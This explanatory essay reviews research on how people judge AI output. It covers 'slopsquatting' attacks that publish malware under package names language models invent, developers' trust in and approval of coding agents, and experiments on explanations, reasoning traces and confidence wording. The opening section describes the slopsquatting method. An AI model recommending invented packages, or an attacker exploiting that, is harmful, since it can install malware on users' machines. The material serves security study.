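Most programs depend on packages, which are components that other people wrote and published. A Python programmer types "pip install" and a name, and the computer downloads whatever package has that name on PyPI, a public registry. Language models sometimes give install commands with made-up names. Usually the command fails, and the programmer learns at once that something is wrong.

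Because anyone can register an unused package name, an attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the names it invents and publish malicious software under them. The next person who follows the same advice will see the installation succeed. Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, according to *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025).

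Running the command is then no longer a safe test, because running it does the damage. Looking up the name in the registry is not enough either, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, because an attacker may have already registered it. The programmer needs to check that it is the right package, which takes more work than checking that it exists.

Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names. The researchers then took 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Recurring names are the ones useful to an attacker, and they also mean that a user cannot confirm a package exists by asking again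 and getting the same answer.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same kinds of question to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. At least one invented package appeared in 2.2% to 3.4% of responses. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the rest. The models answered from memory, and Churilov notes that an agent able to look packages up might avoid the problem.

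Small models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that about 25% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Letting the models use retrieved information before they answered cut this to about 12%.

Attackers do not seem to have exploited this on a large scale. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of these packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

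*Names Can Hurt* (2026) found, more worryingly, that half of the wrong package names from small local models already exist on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. This is compatible with Churilov's result, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it, which leaves out wrong names that somebody had already registered. The install command works the first time for those names.

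### How developers check their work now

The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of nearly 50,000 developers, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI tools, down from 43% a year earlier, even as the share using or planning to use them rose from 76% to 84%. A common complaint was code that is "almost right, but not quite".

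Scepticism does not necessarily lead to better checking. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers spent longer looking at code that researchers had labelled as AI-generated, but did not review it more thoroughly.

Developers may also be thinking about security later in their work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, found that they now think about security when reviewing code, rather than while writing it as they used to. This makes the review more important, and it was during review that the developers in Mousavi's experiment missed the problems.

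Coding agents give programmers actions to check as well as code. An agent asks for permission to run commands, open files and install packages, and the effects may never appear in the finished code. For example, a command can delete data and still leave a program that passes every test. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used such agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

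Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users of agents both hear about more incidents and get tired of frequent permission requests. That seems more likely than hearing about incidents making people careless, but the survey cannot confirm it.

Approving quickly can also be sensible. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong. This approach doesn't catch problems that look normal, such as a command to install a malicious package.

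When asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, the developers mostly wanted agents to be reliable, but more than half of their responses also called for agents with limits, whose actions people can see or undo. If people can undo an action, it is reasonable again for them to test an instruction by trying it. But undoing helps only if somebody notices the mistake, and it cannot take back a password that a malicious package has already sent to an attacker.

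## Long explanations and visible reasoning in chatbot answers

Programmers can test a chatbot's code by running it, but someone who asks about physics or history usually has only the reply to go on. The reply normally includes an explanation of why the answer is right, and newer models may also show their reasoning. The extra text could help a reader spot a wrong answer, but it could also make every answer more convincing.

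### How sure the model is and how sure its users are

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which chatbots normally do not display. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as its next output and rescaled them to add up to one. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability it assigned to "true".

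In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now well out of date.

Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers rated as 80% likely to be right really are right. To measure how far people or models fall short, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence:

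calibration error = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |average confidence in group m − share of group m that is right|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. The calibration gap is the difference between the users' error and the model's. A separate measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

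| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, users | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

On the normal curves used in earlier sections, the users' scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 and the models' scores to about 1. The models' internal numbers were a fairly good guide to which answers to doubt, but very little of that information reached the people reading the explanations. Users who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging answers on it.

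The discrimination gap is similar for all three models, but the calibration gap almost disappears on the trivia questions. The choice of questions may also have made people look more overconfident than they usually are. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident.

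### Longer answers and surer wording

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length and stated certainty of the explanations. The researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, regardless of the models' internal confidence, at each of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, without reasons, in a sentence of about nine words.

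People believed answers much more when the text expressed more certainty, and they also believed longer explanations more. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. The Bayes factor in favour of a difference was 25 between long and short explanations, and over 100 between short explanations and the bare sentence.

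The long explanations, which added about a hundred words, made people more willing to accept an answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 on discrimination with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentences, and the Bayes factor favours no real difference by about four to one. Both scores are lower than with the ordinary explanations, probably because the random statements of certainty misled people.

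Long explanations also contain more reasons than short ones, so the effect may come from the content as well as the word count.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary explanations sound so confident. Developers train models on people's choices between replies, and people tend to choose longer, more detailed ones. Models also usually generate an explanation after the answer, and the text most likely to follow an answer is an argument for that answer, even if the answer is wrong.

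### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

People respond to stated certainty, so a chatbot could be more useful if its wording reflected its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" explanations when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" explanations when it was higher.

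With this matching, users' calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15 for GPT-3.5, from 0.29 to 0.23 for PaLM 2, and from 0.17 to 0.11 for GPT-4o. Their discrimination scores rose from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings, which makes the method look better than it is. But users' average results across all the cut-offs tried for GPT-3.5 were still better than with ordinary explanations.

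The participants were responding to the same words as before, not reading more carefully, but those words now partly reflected the model's confidence. The model can be highly confident in a wrong answer, which would still come with "I am sure".

Matching also did not help people answer the questions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants picked their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those questions.

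### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped people only when the explanations were correct. The researchers asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to decide whether claims were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to be hard to judge. ChatGPT's explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

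Overall, people who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for people who read Wikipedia passages and 59% for people with no help. Using the explanations also took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict.

| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
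|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People were worse off with a wrong explanation than with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, whereas the engineering students in the space-capsule simulation slowed down when they caught a false diagnosis.

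Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared replies from a fictitious chatbot. Each reply was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

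Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was contradictory than when it had a consistent explanation or none. The contradictions arose naturally when the researchers used real chatbots to generate the replies, so these explanations may have been worse in other ways too.

Si's participants used the same clue. When they overruled a wrong explanation, about 41% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. In one case, a reader could notice the contradiction without knowing who Charles Evans Hughes was. ChatGPT rejected a claim that Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

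It is less clear why sources helped. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kim's participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and that Kim's team had vetted the sources for quality. Most people may have been responding to the name of a reputable website. Kim and colleagues warn that real chatbots sometimes cite inaccurate or invented sources, which could mislead users who don't open the links.

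Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict, one click away. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims and chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research". 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0.

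The type of explanation made no significant difference to these choices. People used 39% of the wrong verdicts when the AI justified its verdict, 32% when it explained its uncertainty, and 36% when it did neither. But explanations reduced how much people read. Eighty-three percent of people without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

The experiment probably understates how often people would use a wrong verdict in real life, because participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any.

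### False trust on hard exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could neither look up an answer nor easily work it out. The participants were high school graduates who knew basic mathematics, physics and chemistry but would struggle with the problems, which came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

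The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the working the model generates before it answers. The third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what the largest AI companies show their users. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, written afterwards by a second model told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

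Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

We can use false trust to calculate a different figure, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, because half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of all answers and had a false trust of 47.3%, so they accepted about 54% of the wrong ones (0.573 × 0.473 ÷ 0.5). We also calculated the last column of the table from the published figures.

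| What participants saw | All answers accepted | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 0.16 |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 51.0% | 66.0% | 0.39 |
| For and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 67.7% | 0.54 |

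Acceptance of wrong answers can rise while false trust falls. A one-sided explanation led people to accept more of the wrong answers than they did when they saw the answer alone, but false trust fell because they also accepted many more of the right ones.

These figures do not support several of the paper's main claims. False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges, yet Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with no explanation. People who saw the traces tied for the best accuracy, at about 60%, although the researchers call both kinds of text "persuasive but not informative". Measured by d′, every kind of explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the trace improved it slightly more than the others, but the researchers conclude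 that only the arguments for and against improved it.

With so few people, the ranking of the five conditions is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers accepted runs from 37% to 57% with arguments for and against, and from 44% to 64% with the answer alone. In the paper's regressions, two comparisons of people's judgements were significant at the usual threshold. People accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with arguments for and against (p = 0.017), and judged answers less accurately with the answer alone than with arguments for and against (p = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the 15 comparisons in that analysis.

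The paper also reports results by how well people thought they could solve each problem. On problems they said they could not solve, they judged 47% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 51% with the one-sided explanation and between 57% and 59% with the other three kinds of text. Accuracy was again slightly higher with the trace than with the other two. Arguments for and against did best on problems that people thought they might solve with more time, where accuracy was 64%. Perhaps a reader needs some grasp of a problem to weigh two arguments about it.

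### Arguments for and against as a remedy

Si and colleagues had tried the same remedy three years earlier. Giving people both sides instead of one raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it had got right.

If we count every judgement that matched ChatGPT's verdict as accepting it, d′ was about 0.74 with the one-sided explanation and 0.76 with both sides. The acceptance threshold moved from about −0.8 to −0.2. People were more cautious with both sides, but no better at telling when ChatGPT was right. The comparison is imperfect because people who saw both sides did not see a verdict.

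At these rates, showing both sides helps only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so people who saw both sides were correct on about 69% overall, compared with 74% for those who saw one side.

The same reasoning applies to the exam problems. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, and at that rate people judged answers equally well with the reasoning trace and with the two-sided arguments. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments therefore suit unreliable assistants, or decisions where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

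Readers can also find it hard to weigh arguments for and against an answer. One claim in Si's study was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated this, and its opposing argument gave the correct rank, fifth. A reader who doesn't know the rankings cannot tell which number is right. In one of Palod's examples, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might make on almost any calculus problem, such as getting a sign wrong.

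When asked to argue both for and against a true claim, ChatGPT occasionally wrote that the claim was true even in the argument against it. About 27% of the reasons Si's participants gave for their judgements were that both arguments led to the same conclusion.

### Errors planted in visible reasoning

A reader who reads through a model's reasoning may still miss the faulty step. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 400 moral situations, each described in a picture and a short text. A model reasoned step by step about whether each situation was acceptable. The researchers left some of these chains of reasoning intact and planted one kind of error in the others. They then showed each of 800 people one chain and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error.

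| Planted error | People who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

People probably catch fewer errors in everyday use, when nobody asks them to look. Missing steps were the hardest to notice, perhaps partly because some seemed too obvious to need stating. They were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined reasoning chains from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of them.

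This matters especially for instructions, because a beginner who doesn't know that a refund needs a receipt won't notice if a procedure leaves the receipt out.

AI models that checked the same reasoning also missed many of the omitted steps, but the wording of the prompt made a large difference. They found 31% of the missing steps when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, while the rate of false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at missing steps raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%. Describing the types of error made the models better at telling whether a step was missing, while asking only about gaps made them more likely to report one whether or not it existed. Park and colleagues did not test these prompts on people.

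Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors 50% of the time when the text hedged with words like "might" and "perhaps", 47% with neutral wording, and 41% with words like "definitely" and "obvious". We can't tell from these averages whether people got worse at finding errors or just became less willing to report them.

In Park's study, unlike in Steyvers's experiments, confident wording did not make people trust or agree with the model more. One likely reason is that people already have opinions about moral questions and don't need a model's help. The wording also differed, since Park's answers had confident words scattered through them, while Steyvers's opened with a plain statement of the model's confidence level.

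People who noticed a planted error rated their trust in the model 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who missed one averaged 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 from people who read sound reasoning. This fits the idea that unnoticed errors don't reduce trust, but people who already liked the verdict may have looked less carefully.

### Text that persuades and text that informs

As with detail, an explanation helps readers judge whether an answer is right only if explanations of right answers differ noticeably from explanations of wrong ones. Without such a difference, it can still persuade them to believe the answer.

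Feeling that an explanation has helped is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. We can reconstruct the counts from the published percentages for the reasoning-trace group, which judged 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| Did the trace help? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
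|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| No | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

People accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, when they found the reasoning trace helpful, and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they didn't. But they were asked whether the trace was helpful after they had judged the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

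Participants rated one-sided explanations best for showing how the AI had reached its answer, calling them helpful in 83% of responses, compared with 57% for the traces. But a different model had written those explanations, using only the problem and the answer.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how coherent and understandable it seems to people, faithfulness is how closely it reflects what the model computed, and utility is whether it helps users achieve their goal, such as making better decisions. The one-sided explanations were plausible, but there was no particular reason to assume they were faithful. Even a faithful explanation may not be useful, because an exact record of how a model went wrong only helps a reader who can find the wrong step.

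Contradictions in an answer help readers recognize that it may be wrong, and readers can find them without outside knowledge. This clue may become less useful as models improve, since a better model's wrong answers will probably contain fewer contradictions. The model's internal confidence is also informative, but users benefit from it only if a developer displays it or makes the wording reflect it. The remaining clue is evidence from outside the model, which Warren's participants named most often as the basis for their decisions.

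Even evidence can persuade people for the wrong reasons. Warren and colleagues had removed source names from the documents, so some participants tried to guess how reliable each document was from its format, language and especially its use of statistics. One participant reported that they usually sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although participants couldn't know who the sources were.

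## Reasoning and trivia tests with a chatbot that gave wrong answers

Most participants in the experiments on explanations saw an AI's answer whether or not they wanted one. Outside the laboratory, people can also work out an answer themselves or admit that they don't know it. Two teams of researchers gave participants these options in experiments published in 2026, and many still chose a wrong answer from a chatbot.

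### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents. Anyone can rule this out in seconds, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Finding the right answer, 5 cents, takes a little work.

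Across three experiments, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to puzzles. Most participants had a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to the puzzles and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. These two rates give a discrimination (d′) of about 0.6 and an acceptance threshold of about −1.1.

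The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because the wrong answers it gave were the ones people tend to think of anyway. Someone who had settled on 10 cents before the chatbot gave that answer would still count as having followed it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, five points more than people without it. If they had behaved the same way with a worse chatbot, it would still have helped them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But their confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0%, a larger increase than in their accuracy, and it was not significantly lower among people whose chatbot was wrong on more puzzles.

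### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and the time limit cut accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1%, the lowest of any group, when it was wrong. Even with the time limit, people using a correct chatbot did much better than people who worked alone with no limit.

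The third experiment, with 450 people, tested payment and feedback together. Some participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table gives the share of puzzles solved in the first and third experiments.

| Condition | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
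| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Among people who consulted the chatbot, those given payment and feedback followed 92.2% of its right answers and 57.7% of its wrong ones, compared with 87.6% and 80.0% without payment and feedback. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2) but only slightly more cautious (their threshold moved from −1.0 to −0.8). By contrast, arguments for and against an answer had mostly made Si's participants more cautious.

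Participants given payment and feedback still scored lower with a wrong chatbot than with none. The gap grew from about 12 points to 19, because payment and feedback improved unaided scores more than scores with the wrong chatbot. A chatbot that was wrong half the time raised scores by about seven points on average when participants had neither payment nor feedback, but it did not raise them when participants had both.

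People who trusted AI more were more easily misled. In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a short questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had about a quarter of the odds. In the second experiment, trust again predicted whether people followed the chatbot, but fluid intelligence did not. The link with intelligence is also hard to interpret, because people who can solve a puzzle easily will notice a wrong answer even if they are no more vigilant than others.

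### What "cognitive surrender" means

Many psychologists divide thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. Shaw and Nave add AI as "System 3". They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates a task to a tool such as a calculator but stays in charge of the reasoning.

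A person can slide from one to the other without noticing. In an interview published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw gave the example of someone who finds that AI writes good code and then starts to rely on it for mental health advice, where its accuracy may be very different.

Shaw and Nave used people's answers to distinguish surrender from offloading, although the distinction concerns how people think. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, following it counted as surrender, and overruling it with the correct answer counted as offloading. By this measure, 73.2% of cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

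This test is poor at distinguishing surrendering to the chatbot from offloading work to it. A participant who worked hard on the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as surrendering. So would one who had decided, after some thought, that chatbots are good at puzzles. A participant who rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle unaided would count as offloading, despite having offloaded almost nothing. The 73.2% measures over-reliance, but it doesn't show how much thinking people did.

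### The loss of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people would admit ignorance, which the puzzles did not test. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

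In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the live model. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers showed recorded answers in later experiments. In the last experiment, the answers appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the table, "I don't know" includes blank and random responses, and the percentages are shares of all questions.

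| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

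Access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments. People must therefore have given up some right answers they would otherwise have found, as well as using the AI's answers to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Many people probably copied almost all of the chatbot's answers. One of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle, is on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, and another, a white football kit with blue trim, is partly right. Someone who copied all 18 would score roughly 6% to 11%, and the unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

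The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and they got 10% right.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change how confident people need to be before they answer. The confidence ratings point to a simpler explanation. If people answer whenever they think their chance of being right is high enough, an AI answer that raises their confidence from 30 to 76 will make them answer far more often, even if their threshold stays the same. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate trust in the AI from lower effort or from the effect of fluent text.

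Payment makes it possible to say what the threshold should be. If q is the chance that an answer is right, G the gain for a right answer and L the loss for a wrong one, answering pays when

q × G > (1 − q) × L, or q > L ÷ (G + L)

When a right answer earns $0.10 and a wrong one loses $0.10, people should answer only if they think they are more likely right than wrong. Without payment, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so copying the AI's suggestion is at least as good as saying "I don't know". The low rates of "I don't know" in the unpaid groups are therefore weak evidence of poor judgement.

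The paid groups are more informative. In the third experiment, which reminded participants of the payment rule with every question, paid participants with AI still answered 92% of the questions, but got only about 17% of those right. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for paid participants without AI.

Payment made people more careful. Paid participants in that experiment consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants, and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but its effect was similar with and without AI. The payments were small, so larger ones might have had a bigger effect.

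### Whether following the chatbot was reasonable

Participants could argue that it was reasonable to trust the assistant, because most people have learned that chatbots are usually right about questions like these. The researchers made the assistant much worse than usual, and neither paper reports telling participants how often it would be wrong. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to give wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues found that three leading models could often answer the film questions correctly, although all three failed on one of the six. Someone who believes an assistant is right 90% of the time, and is only half sure of their own answer, should follow the assistant.

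The participants relied too much on the chatbot if we judge them by outcome, because the researchers made sure that its answers were wrong. But relying on it may still have been a reasonable strategy.

Marcoccia and colleagues reply that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe, and the participants had little reason to believe that the assistant was so unreliable.

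Shaw and Nave concede that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Nave said in the interview that it "makes sense to surrender" to an AI that is right. In a 2026 Wharton Executive Education article, he described the goal as a system that helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. Their better reply is that the puzzles were easy to check. Even so, a participant who believed the chatbot was right 95% of the time would have expected to earn only about a cent more by checking a 20-cent puzzle, not counting the lottery.

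Paying participants is a more useful test because payment reveals nothing about how reliable the assistant is. Someone sure that the AI was better at film trivia would have consulted it at least as often when money depended on the answer. Marcoccia's paid participants consulted it less and did better, so some people must have had doubts that they ignored when they had nothing to lose or gain. That is evidence of carelessness, though the change was small and most of the reliance remained.

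Feedback shows people how reliable the assistant is. Shaw and Nave argue that if people defer to a chatbot because they think it is accurate, seeing its errors should weaken their deference. It did, even though each person faced only about three puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. People still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they received, but they had little time to learn. Payment and feedback always came together, so the experiment cannot show which of them weakened deference.

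People also follow errors that researchers did not plant. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Participants adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. However, these questions were unusually hard for the AI, which got 76 of them wrong.

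### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without payment. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the researchers had it argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, they had it disagree with the student and counted how often students switched to its answer. They had told the students that the chatbot might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically.

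| Experiment and feedback | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

In the first two experiments, students had little confidence on the last question, and the assistant argued for the right answer about half the time. The third experiment was a harder test because students had answered the last question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned students to the feedback and no-feedback groups.

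Without feedback, students followed an assistant that had been wrong all four times about as often as one that had been right every time. (The difference between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant.) This was understandable, because both assistants had agreed with each student twice and disagreed twice, so students could tell them apart only by their arguments or by knowing the answers. With feedback, students changed their behaviour. Their trust started high and fell when they saw errors, as we would expect if they had begun with a reasonable belief about chatbots that was wrong in this case.

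So the objection is largely a sound defence of the participants. They had reason to expect good answers, and many relied less on a bad assistant once they could see it was bad. The results with payment show that some could have been more careful from the start. But this defence is not very reassuring, because few chatbot users are told after every answer whether it was right. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask about things they don't know, and that the results of advice on money or careers arrive late and have many causes.

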